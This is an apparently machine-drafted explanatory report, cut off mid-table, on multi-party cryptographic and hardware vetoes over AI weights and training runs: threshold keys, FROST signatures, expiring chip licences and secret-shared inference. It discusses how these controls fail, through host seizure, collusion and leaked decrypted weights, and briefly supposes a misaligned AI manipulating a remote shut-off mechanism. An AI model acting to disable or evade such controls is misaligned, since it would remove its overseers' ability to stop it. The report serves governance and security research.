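# Cryptographic and hardware multi-party control over AI model weights and training runs

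## What is a technically binding veto, and who has proposed one?

Under multi-party control of artificial intelligence, several states or institutions share power over an AI system so that none of them can use it alone. This matters most for a consolidated project, in which one joint organisation develops the most capable AI for several members, replacing competing companies or national programmes. Such a project is attractive partly because its members can share the cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that the data centre for a leading training run in 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Governments have pooled money for expensive science before, as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and proposals for a "CERN for AI" go back to at least 2019. Belfield also points out that a particle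 accelerator has little military use, while advanced AI may be a vital strategic asset, so a member has far more to gain by keeping it for itself.

The members of such a project would vote on what to train and what to release, but the government hosting the data centre would control the police, the power supply and access to the building. Suppose nine states run a project and eight vote against a new training run. If the ninth is the host, it can send the foreign staff home and start the run the same evening. The other eight can respond as they would to any treaty breach, with protests, sanctions, withdrawal of funding or, as a last resort, force. But these responses would come only after the breach, and a host that expects a decisive lead from its AI may not fear them much.

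A technically binding veto, or technical veto for short, is the power to prevent an action by withholding a key or signature that the machines require, whatever the other parties want. A veto written into a treaty, by contrast, depends on the other parties keeping their promise to stop when one objects. Some of the components for a technical veto are already on sale, but it is much less clear whether they can hold up against a state that owns the building housing the machines.

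### The components

The members would be guarding the model's weights, which are physically a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run, copy or alter the model. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. During the run, thousands of specialised chips adjust the numbers repeatedly, which takes months for the most capable systems.

Encryption scrambles such a file, and a short secret called the encryption key restores it. The key is far smaller than the file, so dividing control of the key is much easier than dividing the file. The members can split the key among n holders under a k-of-n threshold, which means that any k of them can use it together but no smaller group can.

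A digital signature shows who approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. In *Governable AI* (2025), a design for binding AI systems to signed rules, the signer's computer reduces the rules to a short fingerprint called a hash, and a security chip uses the signer's private key to turn the hash into a signature. The machine that receives the rules computes the hash afresh and checks the signature with the signer's public key, which anyone may know. This check would reveal any tampering, so the message needs no protection in transit. The design also has a threshold option, under which rules take effect only after M of N authorised people have signed them.

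The members could, for example, sign a licence, which is a permission that expires. Without one, a chip does not work or works only in a restricted way. A licence is a small piece of data that can be sent over any channel, so even chips with no internet connection could receive one, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes.

Before releasing its share of a secret, a key holder also needs to know what will happen to the secret afterward. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data from the machine's own operator, can help with this. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has one, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Such a chip can produce an attestation, a signed report identifying its hardware and the software it is running, which a remote key holder can read before deciding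 whether to release its share. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, an attestation is only as useful as the authority that verifies it. Members who distrust one another would first have to agree on that authority. Attestation doesn't block anything by itself, so the key holder exercises the veto by withholding its share.

### Four powers that "control" can mean

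Control over a model involves at least four separate things, though proposals often describe it as one. Securing one of them does not necessarily secure the others.

The power to decrypt or copy the weights is the most far-reaching, because a readable copy tends to bring the other powers with it. Its holder can run the copy on other chips without anyone's permission and retrain it cheaply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers needed one graphics processor and $200 to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. A lock on decryption therefore loses most of its value once a readable copy leaves the locked machines.

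The power to run a model is narrower, since a member could send it questions every day through a controlled connection without being able to copy it. For most purposes, this access is what members want from the project. It also creates much of the danger, because a host that can run a very capable model without limit has little need for its own copy.

Starting or continuing a training run is another separate power. A host that cannot decrypt the existing model can still train a new one from scratch if it controls the chips. Continuing a run, however, requires the partly trained weights, so a key to those weights would control whether the run can continue.

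The last of the four powers, stopping the machines, is the least selective because it halts harmless work along with dangerous work. It also does not affect copies of the weights that are already stored elsewhere.

| Power | Mechanisms that could govern it | What a refusal does not reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decrypt or copy the weights | Split decryption key; encryption that only particular sealed chips can undo | Readable copies that already exist |
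| Run the model | Calculation on secret-shared or encrypted weights; a model divided among sites; trusted execution environments; a required signature for each job | Readable copies on chips without locks |
| Start or continue training | Chips that need the members' signatures for a large run; a licence that expires during the run | Training on chips without locks |
| Stop the machines | A licence that lapses unless the members renew it; a kill switch at the data centre | Weights and results that have left the data centre |

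### Consent to start and a right to stop

A requirement of consent still works as a veto if the host turns hostile, but a right to interrupt may not. If a chip needs a signature before it starts, the host can't start it by cutting cables or expelling diplomats, because it would still lack the signature. But if a chip runs until somebody orders it to stop, the host can keep it running by blocking the order, since the host controls every wire through which the order could arrive.

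Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in a footnote to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner can block any incoming stop signal. A right to stop therefore has to take the form of consent that the members keep renewing. A stop command sent from Ottawa to a data centre in Texas is of little use against the government that guards the data centre, unless the machines also halt when they receive no signal.

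A member that withholds renewal can't stop a run until the current renewal expires. Petrie and colleagues mention every three months as an example of how often chips might have to install signed updates to keep working. At that interval, a member that changed its mind a week after a renewal would wait almost twelve weeks, and the run it objected to could be over by then. Shorter intervals reduce the wait, but late or lost renewals would interrupt legitimate work more often.

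Whether a member has a veto also depends on who must sign each licence. If every member must sign, any one of them can stop the machines by refusing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), from the same series of papers, also describes a rule under which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. Chips then stop working only if all the licensing states agree to withhold licences, which protects each of these states from being cut off by the others but also means that none of them has a veto.

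### Who has proposed it

The idea predates the current debate about joint projects. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, calls it "shareable execution control", meaning that each stakeholder controls some aspect of a system's execution. Its simplest example is a computer that starts only after several users enter their passwords. It also describes two institutes exchanging control so that each has a say in how the other uses its technology. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for training or running a model only with the agreement of all parties, and suggests that investors who pool money for a shared model might want it. It presents four possible routes as research problems: splitting the model, multi-party computation (calculation on data that no single party can see), homomorphic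 encryption (calculation on data that stays encrypted) and trusted execution environments.

Sastry and colleagues propose distributing a "start switch" for large training runs among several parties, who could digitally vote on or veto how others use large amounts of computing power. Manufacturers would modify AI chips and their software so that processing begins only when all parties have cryptographically signed the workload. The signatories could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper cites as a precedent permissive action links, the locks that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. Sastry and colleagues call their proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and they omit many of the security and engineering details it would need to withstand attack.

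Sastry and colleagues raise two difficulties that would apply to any joint project. The first is that a veto takes power away from whoever would otherwise act alone but gives a great deal of it to each party that can block, and well-meant veto rights have held up desirable projects before. The second is that a party cannot judge a training run it knows nothing about, but the details may be commercial or state secrets. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, and leave the matter to further research.

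The same paper discusses a "CERN for AI" in another section, but without the start switch. If a participating country had serious concerns about the next phase, the project "could temporarily halt", and members could withhold investment. Both are political checks, and the halt would depend on the host respecting it.

Belfield, a co-author of that paper, separates the two ideas even further. His own essay gives multiparty control one short paragraph, where he calls it "akin to distributing a veto". He lists it among the chip features of a proposed non-proliferation agreement, as a way to discourage smuggling, since a diverted chip is useless if the other parties will not approve its work. The US-led joint project he describes elsewhere in the essay has no technical veto. Belfield thinks voting or consensus unlikely and expects the US government to decide after notifying and consulting its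 allies. The allies' leverage is the threat to leave, backed by things the project needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. That leverage is real but slow, and would do more to deny a defecting host its next generation of chips than to stop it from using the ones already installed.

Petrie and colleagues come closest to an engineering design. They propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary processor that can enforce agreed rules. The rules could require several states to approve large new training runs, or require licences signed by all or a majority of a set of governments. An earlier version, in *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), had a k-of-n quorum for changes to the chips' firmware, the built-in software that contains the rules. Petrie and colleagues are confident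 that some variant is feasible, though early ones might have to compromise on security. They have in mind agreements between states with their own data centres, and shared approval of training runs is one of many options they list, for use if milder measures fail.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes building technically binding vetoes into a joint project. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. The United States would host half of the computing power and hold a majority of the votes. To balance this, the project would encrypt the weights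 and distribute parts to the founding members, so that decryption would require two thirds of them to agree. The data centres would also have kill switches to which the leadership of every founding member has access. Forethought says both measures are meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

The note gives little engineering detail. It makes the division of the weights conditional on its being "technically feasible", and describes itself as work in progress from a line of research with no plans to continue. Its wording on kill switches could mean that any founder may stop the machines alone or that the founders must act together, which are very different powers. The draft treaty in the appendix has provisions on equity, votes and the location of the computing power, but none on key shares or kill switches. The treaty's list of major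 decisions, which need more than a simple majority, includes when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but not the start of a training run within the project. A key over existing weights would not prevent a run from scratch either, so the other eight founders would have only the kill switches to stop an unwanted new model.

These texts describe an institution to hold the veto and, separately, a fairly well worked-out mechanism to enforce one, but none of them develops both. Several also share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. In April 2026, Ansari rated the feasibility of twenty hardware mechanisms and put multiparty cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest class, speculative. He found no prototype, and he lists several open questions, including who manages the keys, how the signatories are chosen, and what happens when one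 of them does not answer.

### Four adversaries

A lock is only good or bad against somebody in particular, and four adversaries matter here.

A host that defects is the hardest adversary to guard against, because it holds the machines and has the time and the resources of a state to open them. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance need not be fully tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. That seems right for checking compliance with a treaty, but a veto has to meet a higher standard, because detecting tampering does not bring back weights that the host has already extracted. The veto would even protect the defector in a worse case that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes, where a state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules and then withholds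 its signature from any change to those rules.

If enough key holders collude to meet the threshold, they can combine their shares without breaking the cryptography or telling the remaining members, who may find the collusion hard to discover. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* observes that anyone can prove a signature exists by showing it, but proving that nobody signed would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key.

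Splitting the key makes it harder for an outsider, such as a rival state or a criminal group, to steal the weights, because the thief would have to steal key shares from several holders instead of one. But a joint project also gives thieves more people and places to target, and Forethought lists the strain on information security among the drawbacks of having more actors.

Unlike the other three, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, already runs on the machines the locks are supposed to govern. Sastry and colleagues warn that such a system might manipulate a remote shut-off mechanism to disable computing infrastructure. It might also have helped build the lock, because Petrie and colleagues, in their sketch of how FlexHEG could come about, imagine AI systems writing the software that verifies what the chips are doing and other AI systems checking the result.

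## How can the key to a model be split among several holders?

Cutting a key into pieces is a poor way to share it. If nine members each held a ninth of a 32-byte key, any eight of them could find the missing part by trying every possibility, and the loss of one piece could inconvenience or lock out everybody else. Physical locks can enforce a proper threshold, but the number of locks needed grows very fast. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, cites a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. The smallest solution takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's method gives each scientist a single number.

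### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a curve of degree k−1. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the height of such a curve at x = 0. The dealer who sets up the scheme chooses the rest of the curve at random and gives each holder the curve's height at a different nonzero x. Any k holders can then reconstruct the curve and read off the secret.

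The scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps only the remainder after division by that prime. Take the prime 17 and three members who want any two of them to be able to recover the secret 13. With k = 2 the curve is a straight line, and the dealer picks its slope at random, here 5:

f(x) = 13 + 5x (mod 17)

Holder 1 receives 1, the remainder when f(1) = 18 is divided by 17. Holders 2 and 3 receive 6 and 11, the remainders for f(2) = 23 and f(3) = 28.

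If holders 1 and 3 combine their shares, they know that the line rises from 1 to 11 over two steps, so its slope is 5. The secret is the height at x = 0, which is 1 − 5 = −4, or 13 modulo 17. Holder 1 alone knows only that the height at x = 1 is 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 1; if the secret were 7, the slope would be 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help holder 1, because its share contains no information about the secret. The same is true of any k−1 shares under a higher threshold k.

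The holders can also recover the secret as a weighted sum of their shares. For holders 1 and 3 the weights are 10 and 8, and 10 × 1 + 8 × 11 = 98, which is again 13 modulo 17. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so the parties can calculate them in advance, as *SSNet* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes for its system of computing on shared data. Most methods for using a key without assembling it depend on this weighted sum.

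Shamir had in mind groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and he saw that the threshold also determines how large a minority can block an action. Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights, and any four could prevent it.

### Sharing the key instead of the weights

A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes (TB). The members could apply Shamir's scheme to the whole file, block by block, but each share would then also be 2 TB. No scheme with the same perfect secrecy can have smaller shares, according to a result that *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira, 2025) credits to Karnin and colleagues. Every secret must still be possible to someone who holds k−1 shares, so the last share needs at least as many possible values as the secret has.

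*Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) got around this limit by settling for encryption that no realistic computer can break. The method encrypts the file with a random key, then uses an error-correcting code to spread the encrypted file over n fragments, each 1/k of its size, so that any k of them can rebuild it. It splits the short key with Shamir's scheme and gives each holder one fragment and one key share. The fragments don't need to be kept secret, because they contain only encrypted data.

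For a 2 TB model under a 6-of-9 threshold, each piece is about 0.33 TB. Aureliano and colleagues later reduced the overhead further by spreading the key itself across the pieces, and proved the result optimal under reasonable assumptions about the encryption. For AI weights, this would save about 27 bytes per holder.

| What the members divide | Each holder's piece | All nine pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
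| The weights, with Shamir's scheme | 2 TB | 18 TB |
| The encrypted weights and their key, with Krawczyk's method | 0.33 TB | 3 TB |
| Only the key, with the encrypted file stored whole | About 32 bytes | Under 300 bytes, plus at least one 2 TB file |

Forethought's proposal sounds closest to Krawczyk's method. Compared with sharing only the key, dispersing the encrypted file mainly protects against loss. If the only encrypted copy is in the host's data centre, the host can deny the other eight members the model by deleting the file or refusing to hand it over. If the members hold fragments instead, any six can rebuild the file. Full encrypted backups in several countries would give the same protection, and at 2 TB each they would cost very little for such a project.

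### Creating a key without a dealer

A dealer sees the whole key and could keep it, so members of a project who distrust one another would have trouble choosing one. Distributed key generation removes the need for a dealer. Each holder picks a random curve and sends every other holder one value from it. Each holder's share is the sum of the values it receives and the value it keeps from its own curve.

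Suppose the three holders in the earlier example choose the lines 4 + x, 6 + 3x and 3 + x. Holder 1 adds 5, 9 and 4 to get 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The other two end up with 6 and 11, so all three have the same shares that the dealer handed out. The secret is 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, but nobody has calculated it, because each holder kept its starting number private.

A dishonest participant could still send values that don't lie on one curve, leaving some holders with useless shares. Verifiable secret sharing catches this with a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. In the dealer's version of the example, with all arithmetic modulo 103, the dealer might publish 64¹³ = 76 to represent the secret and 64⁵ = 93 to represent the slope. Holder 2 checks its share of 6 by calculating 64⁶ = 81 and comparing it with 76 × 93², which is also 81. A false share of 7 would give 34 and fail the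 check. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret from 76 by trial and error, but real systems use numbers so large that no ordinary computer could.

Holders can also cheat when the group tries to recover the secret. Krawczyk describes a variant that detects altered pieces using signatures or a kind of fingerprint that requires fewer resources. A 6-of-9 group could then tolerate three false pieces, since six correct ones would remain.

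### Using the key without assembling it

Shamir suggested that a company could sign its cheques with a device that reads shares from three executives' magnetic cards, assembles the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. But anyone who has tampered with the device can keep the key after the first cheque. Threshold cryptography avoids this problem. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a distributed computation that does the work of an ordinary cryptographic algorithm without combining the private key in one place.

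Threshold decryption applies this to stored weights. The members first generate a public key, which anyone can use for encryption, and a matching private key that exists only as shares. When a model is finished, a computer encrypts the weights with a new 32-byte file key, encrypts the file key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted weights and file key. To open the model later, at least k holders each use their share to do part of the decryption, and their combined results yield the file key. The private key stays hidden throughout, so the members can reuse it for the next model.

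Threshold signatures do the same for permissions, such as a licence for a training run. A well-specified example is FROST, set out by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, also known as RFC 9591. It produces Schnorr signatures, which are well suited to sharing because the main step is an addition. A single signer picks a one-time random number r, derives a number c from the message and some public values with a hash, and calculates

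z = r + c × private key

Several holders can therefore each calculate part of z. In the first round of FROST, each participating holder generates two one-time random numbers and publishes a disguised form of each. In the second round, a coordinator sends these holders the message and all the published values, and each holder returns its part of z. The coordinator adds the parts to get z.

This example uses the earlier shares and leaves out a safeguard that FROST adds against forgery. Suppose holders 1 and 3 pick the one-time numbers 2 and 4, and the hash gives c = 3. Holder 1 multiplies its share, 1, by its weight, 10, and by c, then adds its one-time number, 2. The result is 32, which is 15 modulo 17. Holder 3 does the same and gets 11 × 8 × 3 + 4 = 268, which is 13 modulo 17. The two results add up to 28, which is 11 modulo 17. A single signer with the key 13 and the one-time number 6 (2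 + 4) would get 6 + 3 × 13 = 45, which is also 11 modulo 17.

A chip checking the signature would therefore need to store only one public key, not a list of members or the number who must agree. But the signature does not show who signed. If six of nine members secretly licensed a run, the other three could not identify them from the licence, whereas they could if the chip required six separate signatures.

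FROST also requires that a holder never use the same one-time numbers for two signatures, since this can expose its key share. Each holder also has to check what it is signing, because the coordinator chooses the message and may well work for the host. One selected holder can make a signing attempt fail by refusing to take part or sending a bad value. Connolly and colleagues suggest leaving such a holder out of future attempts, so under a 6-of-9 threshold it still takes four holders to block a signature for good.

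These schemes need negligible computation and network traffic compared with the AI itself. In the most common versions of FROST, each number in a message takes up 32 bytes, so a signature by six holders needs roughly 4 kilobytes of traffic, not counting the text they sign. Decrypting the weights takes longer. A single processor core with built-in encryption instructions can decrypt a few gigabytes per second, so 2 TB would take about ten minutes, which is probably less time than officials in six capitals would need to decide whether to agree.

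### When the holders change

A government may leave the project, or a spy may copy one of its shares. Shamir proposed issuing new shares of the same secret by choosing a new curve with the same height at x = 0. If the holders in the example add 3x to their line, it becomes 13 + 8x and the shares change from 1, 6 and 11 to 4, 12 and 3. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new share gets 0 instead of 13. The holders can do this without a dealer if each contributes a random curve that is zero at x = 0. The public key stays the same, so chips that already store it need no update.

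Regular refreshing helps against an attacker who breaks into the holders' systems one after another, because shares stolen in different periods cannot be combined. Brandão and Peralta require teams that submit threshold schemes to NIST to discuss such recovery mechanisms. But refreshing only works if the holders delete their old shares, and nobody can verify that from outside. In a 6-of-9 project, an expelled member could still recover the key with five others that kept their old shares. If the members suspect this, they need a new key and must re-encrypt every protected model.

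The project can also add a member by giving it another point on the existing curve, which leaves everyone else's share unchanged. But this weakens each existing member's veto. If the threshold stays at six, adding a tenth holder raises the number of holders needed to block from four to five.

### Quantum computers and the state of the standards

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key behind a FROST signature from the public key, without any shares. It could also break the older public-key methods for encrypting a file key. A host could therefore store an encrypted model and its encrypted file key today and open both years later. Shamir's scheme is safe because too few shares reveal nothing about the secret, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers generally expect encryption of the weights with a 32-byte key to hold up as well.

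NIST has standardised quantum-resistant replacements for ordinary use, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, but their keys are harder to share among several holders. ML-DSA, for example, discards candidate signatures that would leak information about the key and tries again, and several parties cannot easily make that check without revealing their shares.

In January 2026 NIST issued a call for threshold versions of these and other schemes. Teams must eventually supply a specification, open-source code and performance measurements, which NIST will use to build public reference material and which may lead to recommendations later. NIST lists 60 entries from three rounds of previews during 2026. Three of them, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, are for threshold ML-DSA. Only two entries, Holocron and THQC, are for shared decryption in encryption schemes that NIST itself specifies,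 although other teams propose their own quantum-resistant schemes. NIST has not yet confirmed when the full packages are due.

Even threshold signing, the older technology, has no official standard. RFC 9591 is an informational document from a research group, and NIST's notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022.

A joint project would not have to wait, though. A chip could check six separate ML-DSA signatures, which are only a few kilobytes each, and the members could split each model's file key directly with Shamir's scheme. They would lose some convenience and need to trust the computer that creates the file key, but that computer handles the readable weights anyway.

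### A veto that works once

Krawczyk's recovery procedure ends with the complete secret in readable form, and threshold decryption of a model likewise produces readable weights. On an ordinary server, the operator controls the memory that holds these weights and can copy them to another disk. The copy works without the key, so the other members can no longer block its use by refreshing their shares, expelling the operator or destroying the key. This is true even if they agreed to decrypt the model only for a short test.

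The host may not have to wait for that vote. Ordinary chips process readable weights throughout a training run, so a host could copy the finished model before anyone encrypts it. Threshold decryption protects the model only if someone deletes the readable original, and in a data centre run by the host, that person works under the host's control.

This is a serious problem for Forethought's proposal. By the time the United States had an AGI worth seizing, the model would presumably be running in its data centres, and the founders would already have agreed to decrypt it. The split key would protect only models that the United States had never held in readable form.

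A split key is still useful for backups, for models in transit between countries, and for finished models that the members decide to lock away, provided that no readable copy survives. To keep a veto over a model in daily use, the members would have to prevent the host from ever reading the weights, for example by releasing the key only to sealed processors. Expiring licences are less fragile in this respect, but only if the host's chips will not run without one.

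## Can a model be run or trained while its weights stay secret-shared?

Multi-party computation (MPC) lets the members' computers run the model directly on shares, so the members don't have to trust anyone with readable weights. Each party holds a share of every weight and of every number the model produces along the way, and the parties exchange messages until each has a share of the answer. Researchers have used MPC techniques to run language models with 8 billion parameters, but training is much further behind. The 8-billion-parameter models ran hundreds of times more slowly than usual, and the security depended on nobody cheating.

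### Adding and multiplying on shares

Most MPC systems for AI use a simpler method than Shamir's, in which the shares are random numbers that add up to the secret. Real systems often work modulo 2⁶⁴, but the example below keeps only the last two digits of each result. Suppose parties A and B share a weight, x = 7, as 60 and 47, which add up to 107. They share an input, y = 6, as 91 and 15, which add up to 106.

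A and B can add secret-shared numbers without exchanging messages. To add 7 and 6, A adds its two shares and gets 51, and B adds its two and gets 62. These results sum to 113, which is 13 modulo 100.

Multiplication is harder because the full product includes A's share of x times B's share of y, and neither party knows both. The standard solution is a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The parties hold shares of all three before the calculation starts.

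| Number | Value | A's share | B's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x (weight) | 7 | 60 | 47 |
| y (input) | 6 | 91 | 15 |
| a | 4 | 30 | 74 |
| b | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| c = a × b | 20 | 11 | 9 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, and sends both results to the other. Now they both know that x − a = 3 and y − b = 1. This reveals nothing about the weight, because a was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. The rest follows from a formula that Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, set out:

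xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

A calculates 11 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 30 + 3 × 1 = 50. B uses its own shares and leaves out the last term, which only one party should add, and gets 9 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 74 = 92. The two results add to 142, which is 42 modulo 100, the product of 7 and 6.

The parties can use each triple only once. If they used the same a for two different weights, the numbers they exchange would reveal the difference between the weights. A large model therefore needs an enormous number of triples, and the fastest systems get them from a dealer. This brings back the need to trust a dealer, which distributed key generation had removed for keys. If the dealer told the host that a = 4, the host could calculate the weight as 3 + 4 = 7.

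Three parties can multiply secret-shared numbers without triples. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) splits each number into three shares and gives each party two of them. For every cross term in the product, some party then holds both factors, so each party only has to send one masked number to a neighbour. But any two parties hold all three shares between them and can rebuild the weights.

### Why transformers are slow on shares

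A transformer, the design behind most language models, spends most of its running time multiplying large matrices when run without MPC. MPC handles this fairly well, because the parties can send the messages for a whole matrix at once. The steps between these multiplications are harder because they need more than addition and multiplication.

Even checking whether a number is negative takes several rounds of messages, since neither party can tell from its own share. As *CryptPEFT* (2025) describes, the parties first convert the number into shares of its individual bits. They then have to work together to compute the carries between the bits.

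Activation functions, which a transformer applies to millions of numbers, rely on such comparisons. Dong and colleagues compute GeLU, a common activation function, in four pieces: zero below −4, one polynomial from −4 to −1.95, another from there to 3, and the unchanged input above 3. An ordinary chip would calculate only the piece that applies to the input. If the parties did that, their choice would reveal information about the input, so they make three comparisons, calculate both polynomials every time, and multiply each piece by a secret 0 or 1.

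Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, takes even more steps, and a transformer computes it in every layer. The parties compare scores to find the largest, subtract it from the rest, approximate an exponential by squaring each result five times, add the results, and calculate the reciprocal of the sum.

Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that non-linear steps such as these take over 77% of the time in secure inference (running a trained model under encryption or on shares). The proportion is lower in newer systems that use function secret sharing. The parties in these systems reveal each number with a random mask added, and keys from the dealer let each party calculate its share of a comparison's result without further messages. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, measured the non-linear and rounding steps they wanted to speed up at 56% of the running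 time in Sigma, an earlier system of this kind, and reduced this to 42% in their own. Both figures are for BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters.

### A veto over every answer

A party that refuses to send its messages stops the calculation without exposing the data, according to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025). The survey discusses this as a form of attack, but a member of a joint project could use it as a veto. The member could still refuse after helping to produce a thousand answers, whereas a split decryption key provides no veto once it has been used.

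Every member that wants the power to refuse needs a data centre, because each party must do at least as much computation on its shares as an ordinary run of the model requires. With 64-bit numbers, one party's share of a trillion-parameter model would be 8 TB, four times the size of the original file. Members that can't afford the machines would have to rely on a computing party to refuse on their behalf.

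The questions and answers are secret-shared too, so members wouldn't know what they were computing and could help to design a weapon without noticing. Ma and colleagues raise a similar concern about commercial services, where private questions make misuse harder to detect. They suggest access controls, limits on the number of requests, and checks when the answer becomes readable. A joint project could instead show every question and answer to all computing members, if they were willing to give up that secrecy.

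Revealing some of the numbers inside the model saves time but can be dangerous. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, studied services that train an adapter, a small add-on to a public language model, on another party's data. Some earlier protocols reveal intermediate results to the data owner, who could use the results from just 32 examples to build a copy of the adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. A whole model would be much harder to copy, but the members would be unwise to assume that any intermediate result is harmless to reveal.

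### What rival states would need

Most systems in this field assume semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. This assumption may be reasonable for two hospitals, but a state willing to seize a data centre would presumably also be willing to send a false number. In the earlier example, B could add 1 to its final share and change the answer from 42 to 43, and A could not detect the change.

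Protocols also differ in how many colluding parties they can withstand. An honest-majority protocol fails if half or more of the parties work together. Duan and colleagues calculate on Shamir shares, which limits the threshold k, the number of parties needed to rebuild the weights. Multiplying two shared numbers means multiplying two curves of degree k−1, which gives a curve of degree 2k−2. It takes 2k−1 points to determine that curve, so a 6-of-9 threshold would need eleven parties, and the highest threshold that works for nine is five. All nine would then have to take part in each multiplication, but this wouldn't give each member a reliable veto, because any five could secretly pool their shares, rebuild the weights and carry on without the other four.

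A dishonest-majority protocol protects the weights even if all parties but one collude. Nine members could split every number into nine random shares that add up to it, and eight of them together would know nothing about the weights. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) describes SPDZ, a family of protocols that attach authentication codes to the shares so that the other parties can detect a false one. The parties can also use further cryptography to prepare their own triples instead of relying on a dealer.

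This version would suit rival states. It gives each member a real veto, although a power cut in one country would stop the model just as a refusal would. But the fast results for large models come from systems with weaker protection. Ma and colleagues assume two semi-honest parties and an honest dealer, and describe stronger protection as an important next step. They also mention SHARK, a 2025 system that uses function secret sharing to protect against parties that cheat.

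Tests of BOLT and FuseFSS give some idea of how much the dealer helps. BOLT, which combines MPC with homomorphic encryption and involves only two parties and no dealer, took five to six minutes and 58 gigabytes (GB) of traffic to process 128 tokens (words or parts of words) with a BERT model. FuseFSS took 1.1 seconds with BERT-base and sent 0.9 GB per party, after the dealer had supplied 13.7 GB of keys. BOLT ran on ordinary processors and FuseFSS on graphics processors (GPUs), so the dealer accounts for only part of the difference.

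### Speed within one building

In 2023 Dong and colleagues reported the first MPC run of a model with 7 billion parameters, Meta's LLaMA-7B, at about five minutes per token. BumbleBee, a two-party system, takes about eight minutes per token for the same model on ordinary processors, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

FuseFSS is much faster. Each party had one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, and the time the system spent on messages implies a very fast local connection. LLaMA-7B took 5.6 seconds to process 16 tokens. The slightly larger LLaMA-3.1-8B took 10.6 seconds for 64 tokens, compared with 12.5 seconds in Sigma. The dealer had to supply 160 GB of single-use keys for this one pass through the model.

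These figures may make the method look more efficient than it would be for a veto, because Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. They mainly want to protect the user's question. Their method also works with secret-shared weights, but the parties must then exchange messages to multiply by a weight, which they don't need to do when the weight is public.

Results for larger models are scarce. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 defences for commercial AI services and found that most tests of cryptographic inference use models no larger than about the size of BERT. A trillion-parameter model has 125 times as many parameters as LLaMA-3.1-8B.

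### The effect of distance

A round is an exchange in which the parties must wait for one another's messages before continuing. Ma and colleagues estimate running times on slower networks by adding computation time, data transfer time, and the number of rounds multiplied by the network's round-trip delay. Their published estimates imply about 93 rounds per layer, for a total of about 1,115 in BERT-base and 2,230 in BERT-large, which has twice as many layers.

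If larger models need the same number per layer, the waiting time for one pass can be calculated from the network delay. *LRD-MPC* (2026) uses 35 milliseconds (ms) as the average delay between northern and southern cities in the United States. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip between Washington and Tokyo, about 11,000 km apart, takes at least 110 ms.

| Model | Rounds per pass | Sites 200 km apart (2 ms) | Northern to southern US (35 ms) | Washington to Tokyo (110 ms) |
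| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
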